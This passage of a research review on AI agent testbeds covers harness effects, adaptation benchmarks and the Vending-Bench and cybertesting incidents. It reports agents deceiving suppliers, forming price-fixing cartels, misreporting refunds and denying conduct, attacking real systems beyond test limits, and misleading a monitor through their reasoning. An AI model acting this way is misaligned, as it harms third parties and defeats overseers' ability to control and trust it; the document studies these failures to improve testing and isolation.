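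Changing the language also changed how the models ranked. In English, GPT-5 made more errors than three of the other four models, but in Chinese it made the fewest. A company with Chinese-speaking customers could therefore pick the wrong model by relying on the English scores, even if it expected every score to drop.

A testbed can have a small G and still be inaccurate, because its errors can cancel. Suppose a simulated shop has gullible suppliers, who add $2,000 to an agent's profit, and unusually fussy customers, who reduce it by $2,000. G is zero for this agent, but the same simulator would predict too much profit for an agent that relies more on bargaining.

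Liu and colleagues recommend a method from robotics in which testers deliberately vary the simulator. They might add typing errors, duplicate tools, timeouts or hidden fees, changing one part at a time. This shows which mismatches between the simulator and the real system would hurt an agent, but testers still need observations from the real system to know which ones the agent will encounter.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

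Deploying a tested model in different software changes the agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as a function B(M, H) of the model M and the harness H. It divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, and their interaction, which arises when a harness helps one model more than another.

Results they cite from a small set of software-repair tasks show how the split works:

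| | SWE-Agent harness | HAL Generalist harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The model averages lie 11 points from the overall average, and the harness averages lie 17 points from it. Both models lose exactly 34 points between harnesses, so the interaction is zero and the variance is 11² + 17² = 410. The harness contributes 289 of this, or 70%. Sonnet leads with both harnesses, so here a buyer would choose the same model with either one, but would misjudge its success rate by 34 points if they tested it with one harness and deployed it with the other.

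Model rankings become unreliable when the interaction between the model and the software around it is large. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair, adding one search sub-agent to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Simple changes can also matter. In a case from the software company Vercel, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

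Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved to Claude Code. But the spread between models is small partly because the comparison leaves out weaker ones, and much of the evidence comes from programming tasks. Among the testbeds described earlier, the harness mattered more than the model in Agent Market Arena, but not in every ReLiveGym task.

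One recommendation is that testers disclose the harness and either use the same one for every model or test each model in several. Using the same harness allows a clean comparison between models, but the comparison holds only for that harness. For a deployment decision, the most useful score comes from the harness the company will run.

### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

An agent's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks the people it deals with are real, which makes Andon Labs' findings of misconduct hard to interpret. Many of these findings come from Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

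Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. According to Claude World's summary of the lab's findings, this claim won it a 40% price cut, but it was buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. It also invented lower quotes from other distributors. At the end of the year, it listed refunds it had not paid among its successes.

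In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that the model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, still joined cartels, though less often, and earned less money. The next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to the earlier behaviour. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, while Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did.

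The lab then ran 24 more business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination. Even so, it finished the Arena behind both rivals.

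In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a vending-machine simulation. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus itself invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

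By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs found no collusion by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Findings about one version of a model are evidently poor predictors of how the next version will behave.

### Playing a game or showing a disposition

These models may have been treating the simulation as a game to win. According to the news report *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the agent's instructions were to do whatever it took. The profile *Andon Labs* quotes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. Management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If the models were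 only playing a game, they would deal honestly with suppliers they believed to be real.

Alternatively, pressure to make money may bring out a disposition that would also appear in real work. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it under the name of market stabilisation. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when the lab tried to induce it, which would be odd if it regarded everything as a game. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. Training that singled out well-known crimes could produce the same pattern.

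Coercive behaviour has appeared outside simulations. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. Evidence from real shops gives less support to the second reading. Project Vend's shopkeeper lost money mainly by being too generous, but it was an older model and its customers kept asking for favours.

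Anthropic's assessments fall between the two readings. Anthropic classes Fable 5's price-fixing as biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the situation in whatever way justified its actions. Anthropic therefore treats the behaviour as a fault in the model even though the market was fictional. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before reports of the model's conduct in the Arena. The description and the reports could both be accurate, because a model that rarely deceives people across a broad set of tests may still do so often when its only goal is profit.

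Even if the models were dishonest only because they thought they were playing a game, a company could not rely on their honesty in real work unless the models could tell real work from a game. A model that is honest only towards people it believes are real becomes dangerous when it mistakes real people for simulated ones.

### Simulated in the prompt, real in fact

Four Claude models made this mistake, or a similar one, in the cybersecurity tests introduced in "What a closed-loop testbed is". Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company and was wrongly told in its prompt that there was no internet access.

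Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and then entered a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked that company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it realised that its target was real.

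In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It then entered a third party's system.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about those beliefs. It instead blamed the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue with a task even when this could do harm.

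To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result separately. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the system as real for about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but its earlier decisions seem to have affected how it interpreted later results.

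Anthropic also edited the records of the incidents at chosen points and let the models continue from there:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Reruns that acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
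| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote far more often that the target might be real, but it acted no differently. It gave up the original plan only when the tool output included an explicit line saying that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission, so only information about permission changed what it did.

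A reminder of the task's limits worked best when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. A single warning at the start of a run lasting thousands of steps may therefore have little effect.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training. Many of its training environments are simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic also left some early exercises out of Mythos 5's final training that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

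Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication of misconduct this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of such cases, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Opus 4.7 did so in only 22%, although it had attacked a real company in four earlier runs, so a fairly low rate in simulation does not guarantee safety.

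The percentages are also hard to apply to deployment. The program that ran these simulations was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and in every run with severe harm, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Another incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Mythos 5. This time the institute had connected the model to the internet deliberately, as was then its normal practice, and had turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts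 to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

UK AISI couldn't tell at first how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) described a replay of the scenario in which telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

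This seems to conflict with Anthropic's reruns, where a plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from following its original plan. A difference in the settings may explain the conflict. Anthropic restarted the model partway through a record of a real incident, which contained output from the real internet. The institute's replay was a simulation, so its statement about a real person was false, and a model that noticed other signs of a simulation had some reason to doubt it. But doubt doesn't explain the cases in which the model itself said that real people would be harmed.

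Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is a sensible default because, if testers excused every such case, a model could escape blame by writing that nothing was real.

The same doubt applies to good behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage when four models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. How reassuring this result is depends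 on whether the models took the laboratory to be real.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower its score for skill. This may have happened to Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2, where the model mistook customers' complaints for exam questions, 新智元 reports.

### Isolation that doesn't depend on the prompt

A false statement in the prompt can make real evidence look fake. Suppose an agent trusts its instructions, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the testers have built an imitation internet and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have left a real connection open by mistake. When it finds a working connection, an imitation is ten times as likely, so it is reasonable to guess that the connection is fake. If it then sees two independent signs that are each five times as likely on the real internet, the odds become 25 to 10 in favour of a real connection. By this reasoning,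 Mythos 5's first guess was excusable, but it should have changed its mind later.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write limits as instructions rather than claims about the environment. If a connection turns out to be open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" is false and the agent has to guess what else is false.

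An agent may ignore an instruction. The company's other requirements concern the environment itself. By default, the test should run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Every task should have a permitted solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 case suggests that testers should also check that the command for giving up works.

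The next safeguard is live monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the summer's incidents, though the causes differed. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of a closed environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and UK AISI had connected its own on purpose.

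A monitor also has to judge actions by more than the agent's explanations. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too.

These measures protect outsiders, but they make the test less like deployment, where an agent often has internet access. Testers can recover some of the realism by building imitation websites and services inside the sealed environment. Better imitations make it harder for an agent to tell a test from deployment, so it needs instructions that apply in both.

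### Matched runs with recorded predictions

Even with better simulators, finding out how much behaviour carries over requires running the same agent in a testbed and in the system it stands for, then comparing the results. The experiment with two laboratory heaters, described in "Simulated industrial plants", is a small example. Both PID control and GPT-3.5 performed better in simulation than on the real heaters, but their ranking was the same.

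For a business agent, researchers could base a simulated shop on a real one and use the same model, harness and instructions in both. Before the real run, they would publish the simulation's predictions for profit, the ranking of several agents and the frequency of each kind of misconduct. Without predictions recorded in advance, they could explain away almost any result by citing one of the four kinds of mismatch.

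Such a test could distinguish between the two readings of Vending-Bench. Suppose an agent lies in 60% of its negotiations with simulated suppliers. It should lie in roughly 60% of real negotiations if this reflects a stable disposition, and in almost none if it was only treating the simulation as a game. Ten real negotiations without a lie would be strong evidence against a stable disposition, since an agent that lies 60% of the time has a 0.4¹⁰ chance of this, or about 1 in 10,000, if the negotiations are independent. Six lies in ten would be equally strong evidence against the game explanation.

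The researchers would also need to vary what the agent believes. They could tell some agents in the simulation that the suppliers are real and others that they are not, while giving the agent in the real shop only true information. If the statement changed how often agents lied in the simulation, belief would account for part of the gap. Asking agents what they believe is less reliable, because their answers can depend on what they are told about who will read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer.

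The suppliers would have to agree to take part, which could make them more alert than usual. A spending limit would cap the damage. Researchers can't run the real-world half of the experiment for cyberattacks or plant accidents, but they could still record predictions from simulated runs and compare them with later incidents, as long as companies disclose them in enough detail.

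## How agents behave when conditions change

A simulated shop that matches a real one on the day of the test may no longer match it a month later, because the real one has changed. Testers disagree about how to find out whether an agent would cope with such changes. Some build a change into the testbed themselves. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) take computing tasks that an agent can already solve and break one thing the solution relied on. Others take changes from real records. EnterpriseArena, the simulated company in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, uses 11 years of actual economic history.

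A tester who inserts a change knows what changed and when, and can run the same task without it. But the tester also chooses how severe the change is, which partly determines how much performance drops. Real history contains changes of realistic size in realistic combinations, but it happened only once, and nobody can say exactly which part of it caused a failure. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. It tests agents on 352 invented variants of 89 command-line tasks and on sequences of programming tasks built from the actual histories of software projects.

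### Measuring the effect of a change

The basic method for measuring the effect of a change is to run the same model, harness and seed with and without the change and take the difference in results. Comparing agents by the percentage points they lose can mislead when their initial success rates differ. On one of Singh and colleagues' task sets, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 93.2% to 71.7% and Mistral Large 3's fell from 32.4% to 10.3%. Both lost about 22 points, but GPT-5.5 kept 77% of its initial success rate and Mistral Large 3 kept only 32%.

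Detection delay, the time between a change and the first sign that the agent has noticed it, depends heavily on how visible the change is. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulates a monitor that updates its belief after every observation. If a warning sign appears in 2% of observations when a tool works and 30% when it has degraded, the monitor needs about five observations on average to become 90% sure. If the sign appears in 90% of observations after the change, the monitor needs 1.25 on average.

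A monitor that constantly raises the alarm has a very short detection delay, so testers must also count false alarms. They must count missed changes too. In one experiment in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only one of three runs detected the change, so an average delay would have covered only that run. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that passive observation cannot reveal some changes. For example, when a shop sells out every day, an agent can detect a rise in demand only by ordering more stock.

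Recovery time is how long the agent takes to return to a stated level, such as 95% of its earlier profit. But conditions may have become permanently worse, in which case even a perfect manager would never get back there. A reference policy, meaning another way of running the same system through the same change, helps to separate bad management from bad conditions:

| | Profit before | Profit after | Loss |
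|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Reference | 1,100 | 900 | 200 |

The agent lost 400, but the reference also lost 200, so only the remaining 200 counts against the agent. Dynamic regret is the sum of the agent's shortfalls against the best policy for each period. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) recommends it as one of the measures to use in place of a single average.

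Even a simple policy can be a useful reference for judging agents. *OutfitterBench* (2026), a test of resource allocation over a season, includes a fixed policy called Calendar, which made about 1,120 yuan. Claude Opus averaged 636 yuan, little more than half as much. Three of the seven models beat Calendar in at least one of the two simulated worlds, and only GPT Sol beat it in both.

### Eleven years as a finance chief

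In EnterpriseArena, the agent manages the finances of a consumer lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

Each month the agent takes one action. It can close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for new money by borrowing or selling shares, or pass, so it can't close the books and ask for money in the same month. If it hasn't closed the books recently, it sees only raw records and old reports. Before acting, it may make up to 20 enquiries, such as a cash check, a market analysis or a forecast, and each one takes $5,000 off the final score.

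The chance that a request succeeds is a market factor multiplied by a company factor. For shares, the company factor is 0.75ⁿ after n successful sales. For debt, the factor starts to fall when debt exceeds half of equity and reaches zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later.

Suppose the market factor is 60%, the company has already sold shares twice and its cash will run out in three months. Another sale succeeds with a probability of 0.6 × 0.75², or about 34%, and the money arrives in time in half of those cases, so a single request has about a 17% chance of saving the company.

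The economy follows real data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates disguised so that a model can't recall what happened next. The company's margins and growth vary randomly from month to month. Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, ran the company under the same rules. The table shows them alongside five of the eleven models.

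| | Runs survived | Average months | Money raised | Peak cash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 131 | $207m | $181m | $152m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $92m | $100m | $79m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $62m | $54m | $26m |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | $26m | $52m | $16m |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | $2m | $39m | $0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 38 | $0 | $39m | $0 |

The paper reports that 16% of the models' runs survived. This matches the rate for the ten models other than Gemini, while the average of all eleven survival rates is 19%. The small Qwen model survived four of its five runs and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model only one of five, but with so few runs the difference could still be luck. All of these models are now several generations old.

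Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favourable to adverse. By then the professionals had a large reserve, having built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months.

### Foresight, reaction or caution

The paper concludes that the agents failed to anticipate the downturn, but its results suggest that many of them would have failed anyway. Llama 3.3 never raised any money, which makes it an accidental no-action baseline, and its company lasted 38 months on average. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months, and its company lasted 43. A company that raises no money seems to run out of cash after about this long, so without runs in a steady economy, it's impossible to tell how much the downturn contributed to the failures.

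In one GPT-5.4 run, cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24 and fell to $1.9 million in month 34, before the period when most failures occurred. It recovered to $15 million by month 52. The agent could have learned from this near-bankruptcy, without any forecast, that the company should hold more cash. Instead, it stopped checking the balance. In month 58 it described cash of $6.3 million as healthy, but that was the previous month's figure, and the company had $0.55 million left. The company went bankrupt a month later.

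By contrast, in the run that the paper describes, Qwen3.5-397B made dozens of forecasts and market checks but never closed the books. It asked for emergency funding in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the money could not arrive in time. Both agents had evidence of trouble but did too little about it, so a slow reaction explains these cases better than a lack of foresight.

The professionals' success doesn't prove foresight either, because anyone who expects some recession within 11 years would want a reserve, even without knowing when it will come. The scoring also rewards this caution. A company's score is five times its last year's revenue plus its cash, minus the cost of enquiries, with no deduction for selling shares. The professionals ended with $137 million in cash, about 90% of their score. GPT-5.4 avoided selling shares partly to protect existing shareholders from dilution, which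 is a sensible concern in a real company but doesn't affect the score here.

A rule-based baseline would help settle the matter. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen et al., 2026), which also tests newer models on EnterpriseArena, gives one suitable rule: request funds when projected cash falls below a safety buffer, early enough to allow for the delay, and never while another request is pending. If a program following this rule survived most runs, survival would show discipline rather than an ability to predict the economy.

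### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues' method, AGNI, avoids this uncertainty about causes by changing one thing in a task, so that they can run both the original and the altered version. A language model studies a successful solution and lists the conditions it relies on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. AGNI then changes one of these conditions, for example by making the folder read-only. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails and GPT-5.5 can find another that works.

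Seven models each made five attempts at 345 pairs of tasks from three collections:

| Task collection | Pairs | Average success, original | Average success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Agents that solved more of the original tasks did not always adapt better when the tasks changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4 mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89.4% and 74.2%. These averages don't predict how much an ordinary software update would hurt performance, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the old solution.

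In a third version of each Endless Terminals task, the instructions described the change but not how to respond to it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change while working. A company that controls the system could avoid much of this loss by telling its agent about each update.

More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4 mini solved 61.9% of the changed tasks at high effort, compared with 41.5% at low effort. Kimi K2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

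### Rules that drift without notice

AGNI's changes are in place before the agent starts, whereas *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules partway through, after the agent has had time to learn them. In each of the 256 episodes, the agent sees cases described by several numbers and picks one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which response is best. Before each batch of scored cases, the agent can test the rule as often as it likes on cases it designs itself.

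At some point the rule changes so that one factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. The agent isn't told, but its results get worse. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.9 and GPT-6 Luna 35.1. The other four models, all small open ones, scored between 8.1 and 37.7.

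Six of the eight models had learned enough before the drift for it to lower their performance. Their performance fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the drift and recovered only partly. In the last two batches, it was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

Wang and colleagues also ran the episodes with a stable rule, which raised scores by an average of 6.2 points. This gain is much smaller than the immediate drop because it is averaged over whole episodes, including the time before the drift. Letting agents keep the evidence from past scored cases helped more, by 9.4 points. Forcing them to run more tests of their own lowered scores by 2 points on average. The agents apparently needed to choose better tests more than they needed to run more of them.

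### A grid where everything changes

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines many changes in one game. The agent must find three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. Hazards spread to neighbouring squares. Every 25 steps the "weather" changes how reliably actions work, and every 50 steps the agent jumps to another square. After 100 steps, its movements fail more often and looking farther uses more energy.

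The five models, none of which is a current leading model, each played 50 games at each grid size. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%, GPT-5 mini won 34% and Qwen3-235B won 2%. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro still led with 38%, and GPT-5.2 fell to 26%.

The game is a weaker test of adaptation than it appears. On the smallest grid, the four better models took only 23 to 43 steps on average in the games they won, so a typical win came after one change of weather and before the first jump. The main results also include no matched games without these changes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied some factors one at a time, and some results were odd. GPT-5.2, for instance, won nearly every game when it jumped every 10 steps. A jump may move an agent out of a dead end, but chance is an equally good explanation because each of these figures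 comes from only five games.

The harness also writes an entry in the agent's event log when the environment shifts, so a failure in this game can't show that the agent would have missed an unannounced change.

### From noticing to a new plan

An agent can fail after a change because it doesn't notice the change, misjudges its cause, or understands the cause but keeps following its old plan. These failures need different remedies but produce the same final score.

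Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label every turn of the agents' attempts on the Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised that something had changed about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the cause in 78.5% and to revise its approach in 77.5%. Grok reached a diagnosis in only 55.3% and a revision in 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. (GPT-5.5 was judging its own attempts along with the others', which could flatter it, though its success rates point the same way.)

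Noticing the change was a bigger problem in AdaExploreBench, where no error message marks it. Wang and colleagues asked the agents to state the rule before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, and in 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

Agents that noticed a change often identified only part of it. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified which factor had gone and which had replaced it but missed the factor whose effect had reversed. In 4.1%, they caught the reversal but missed the replacement. Agents may miss reversals more often because, once they have decided that a factor matters, they see little reason to recheck the direction of its effect.

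Lv and colleagues, whose altered multiplication tool appeared in the first section, show that two kinds of training can produce different failures. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B by imitation of correct examples and by reinforcement learning. Then they made a tool that the task required return a fatal error, with no alternative available. The right response was to say that the task was impossible.

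The model trained on examples had learned from cases in which every tool call succeeded, and it ignored the error and answered as if the tool had worked. The model trained with rewards had learned from tasks that always had a solution, and it typically acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. Better error monitoring might help the first model but would do little for the second.

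More training on clean examples made the model worse at handling redirections. Before training, it lost 8.5 points when a tool's reply redirected it to a different tool. After 800 steps of imitation, it lost 45.3 points. When Lv and colleagues mixed in examples with errors and redirections, the loss fell to 5.3 points.

### Notes that outlive the facts

Many harnesses keep an agent's history short by replacing it with notes. EnterpriseArena clears the conversation every month and shows the agent its five latest notes, and CEO-Bench's harness does something similar every week. A note that was accurate when written can be wrong after conditions change, and the details that would cast doubt on it may be gone. For example, a shopkeeper who writes only "demand is 10 a day" loses the fact that the shelf was empty by closing time, which suggests that demand may have been higher.

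Such notes are hard to correct because they don't show their age or source. *GLOVE* (2026) distinguishes explicit drift, where an action visibly produces a different result, from implicit drift, where the result looks the same but its value has changed. If a tool's name changes, an outdated note about it will soon cause an error, but an outdated note about which product customers prefer can mislead the agent for months.

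*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 everyday scenarios to test whether models can tell when a stored belief is out of date. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when a user's question contained it. They also struggled to recognize that one change can invalidate several related memories. The tests concern facts about a user, but a shop agent with the same difficulty might keep trusting its notes on a supplier's delivery times after learning that the supplier has closed.

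Deleting old notes only partly solves the problem, since old conditions sometimes return. Xu and colleagues found that a memory holding only the latest state fails when an older version of a program is still in use somewhere. They addressed this by keeping a history of every change to the memory and the reason for it. This raised accuracy by an average of only 1.5 points, and the share of task sequences solved from start to finish by 3.7 points. Accuracy was low to begin with, as agents averaged 39.6% across the whole suite.

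Agents that frequently rewrite their notes introduce new errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better when they could keep records of individual episodes than when the harness forced them to merge everything into general lessons. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) proposes having a second agent use read-only tools to check the notes against the environment after each task.

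An agent can have past evidence available and still use it poorly. Wang and colleagues tested seven models with past cases left visible, and only Qwen3.8-27B did worse. It had cut back its own testing the most and may have relied on evidence from before the drift.

### Decline when nothing has changed

An agent's results can also get worse over a long run even when the environment stays the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this with nine models, all now old. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. With two links, seven of the nine models succeeded every time. With 16 links, the best model succeeded 33% of the time, and GPT-4o mini succeeded 7% of the time.

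Some decline over long runs is inevitable when every step has to be right, because an agent's errors compound just as a simulator's do. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting 16 steps in a row right. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Early mistakes probably account for much of this drop, because later steps built on them.

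A full memory was not the main cause. When Mittal shortened the history that the agent saw, success fell faster with the number of steps, which is a warning against trimming an agent's history just to save money. (The paper's forecasts for other benchmarks are unreliable. It predicts 42% success over eight steps from a reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.)

This decline is easy to mistake for a failure to adapt, because testers usually introduce a change in the middle or near the end of a run. Suppose the agent whose profit fell from 1,000 to 600 would have dropped to 900 by then even without the change. The change then reduced its profit by 300, not 400. The reference, a fixed program whose performance doesn't decline over a run, lost 200. The agent therefore lost 200 more than the reference, 100 from the ordinary decline and 100 from adapting badly.

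The distinction matters because restarting the agent with good notes may fix the first problem without helping with the second. In AdaExploreBench, Llama 3.1 8B kept getting worse after the drift and ended at 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues think the long history may have caused this decline. SRE-Marathon has a related difficulty because the number of faults rises during the run.

Measuring how much an agent's performance would have declined anyway requires a run of the same length without the change. AdaExploreBench includes such runs, but EnterpriseArena doesn't. AGNI compares whole tasks with and without a change, so both tasks in a pair start from the same point, but the changed tasks take slightly longer and give the agent a few more chances to make mistakes.

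### Whether adaptation carries over

The best evidence that adaptation is a stable trait comes from AGNI's three task collections. The table divides each model's success on the changed tasks by its success on the originals:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83% | 70% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 70% | 83% |
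| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 61% | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49% | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37% | 33% | 48% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37% | 32% | 33% |

The same three models lead in every column, GPT-5.4 mini is always fourth, and Mistral is always last. But all three collections consist of command-line tasks and use the same harness and method of making changes, so a consistent ranking is easier to find here than across more varied tests.

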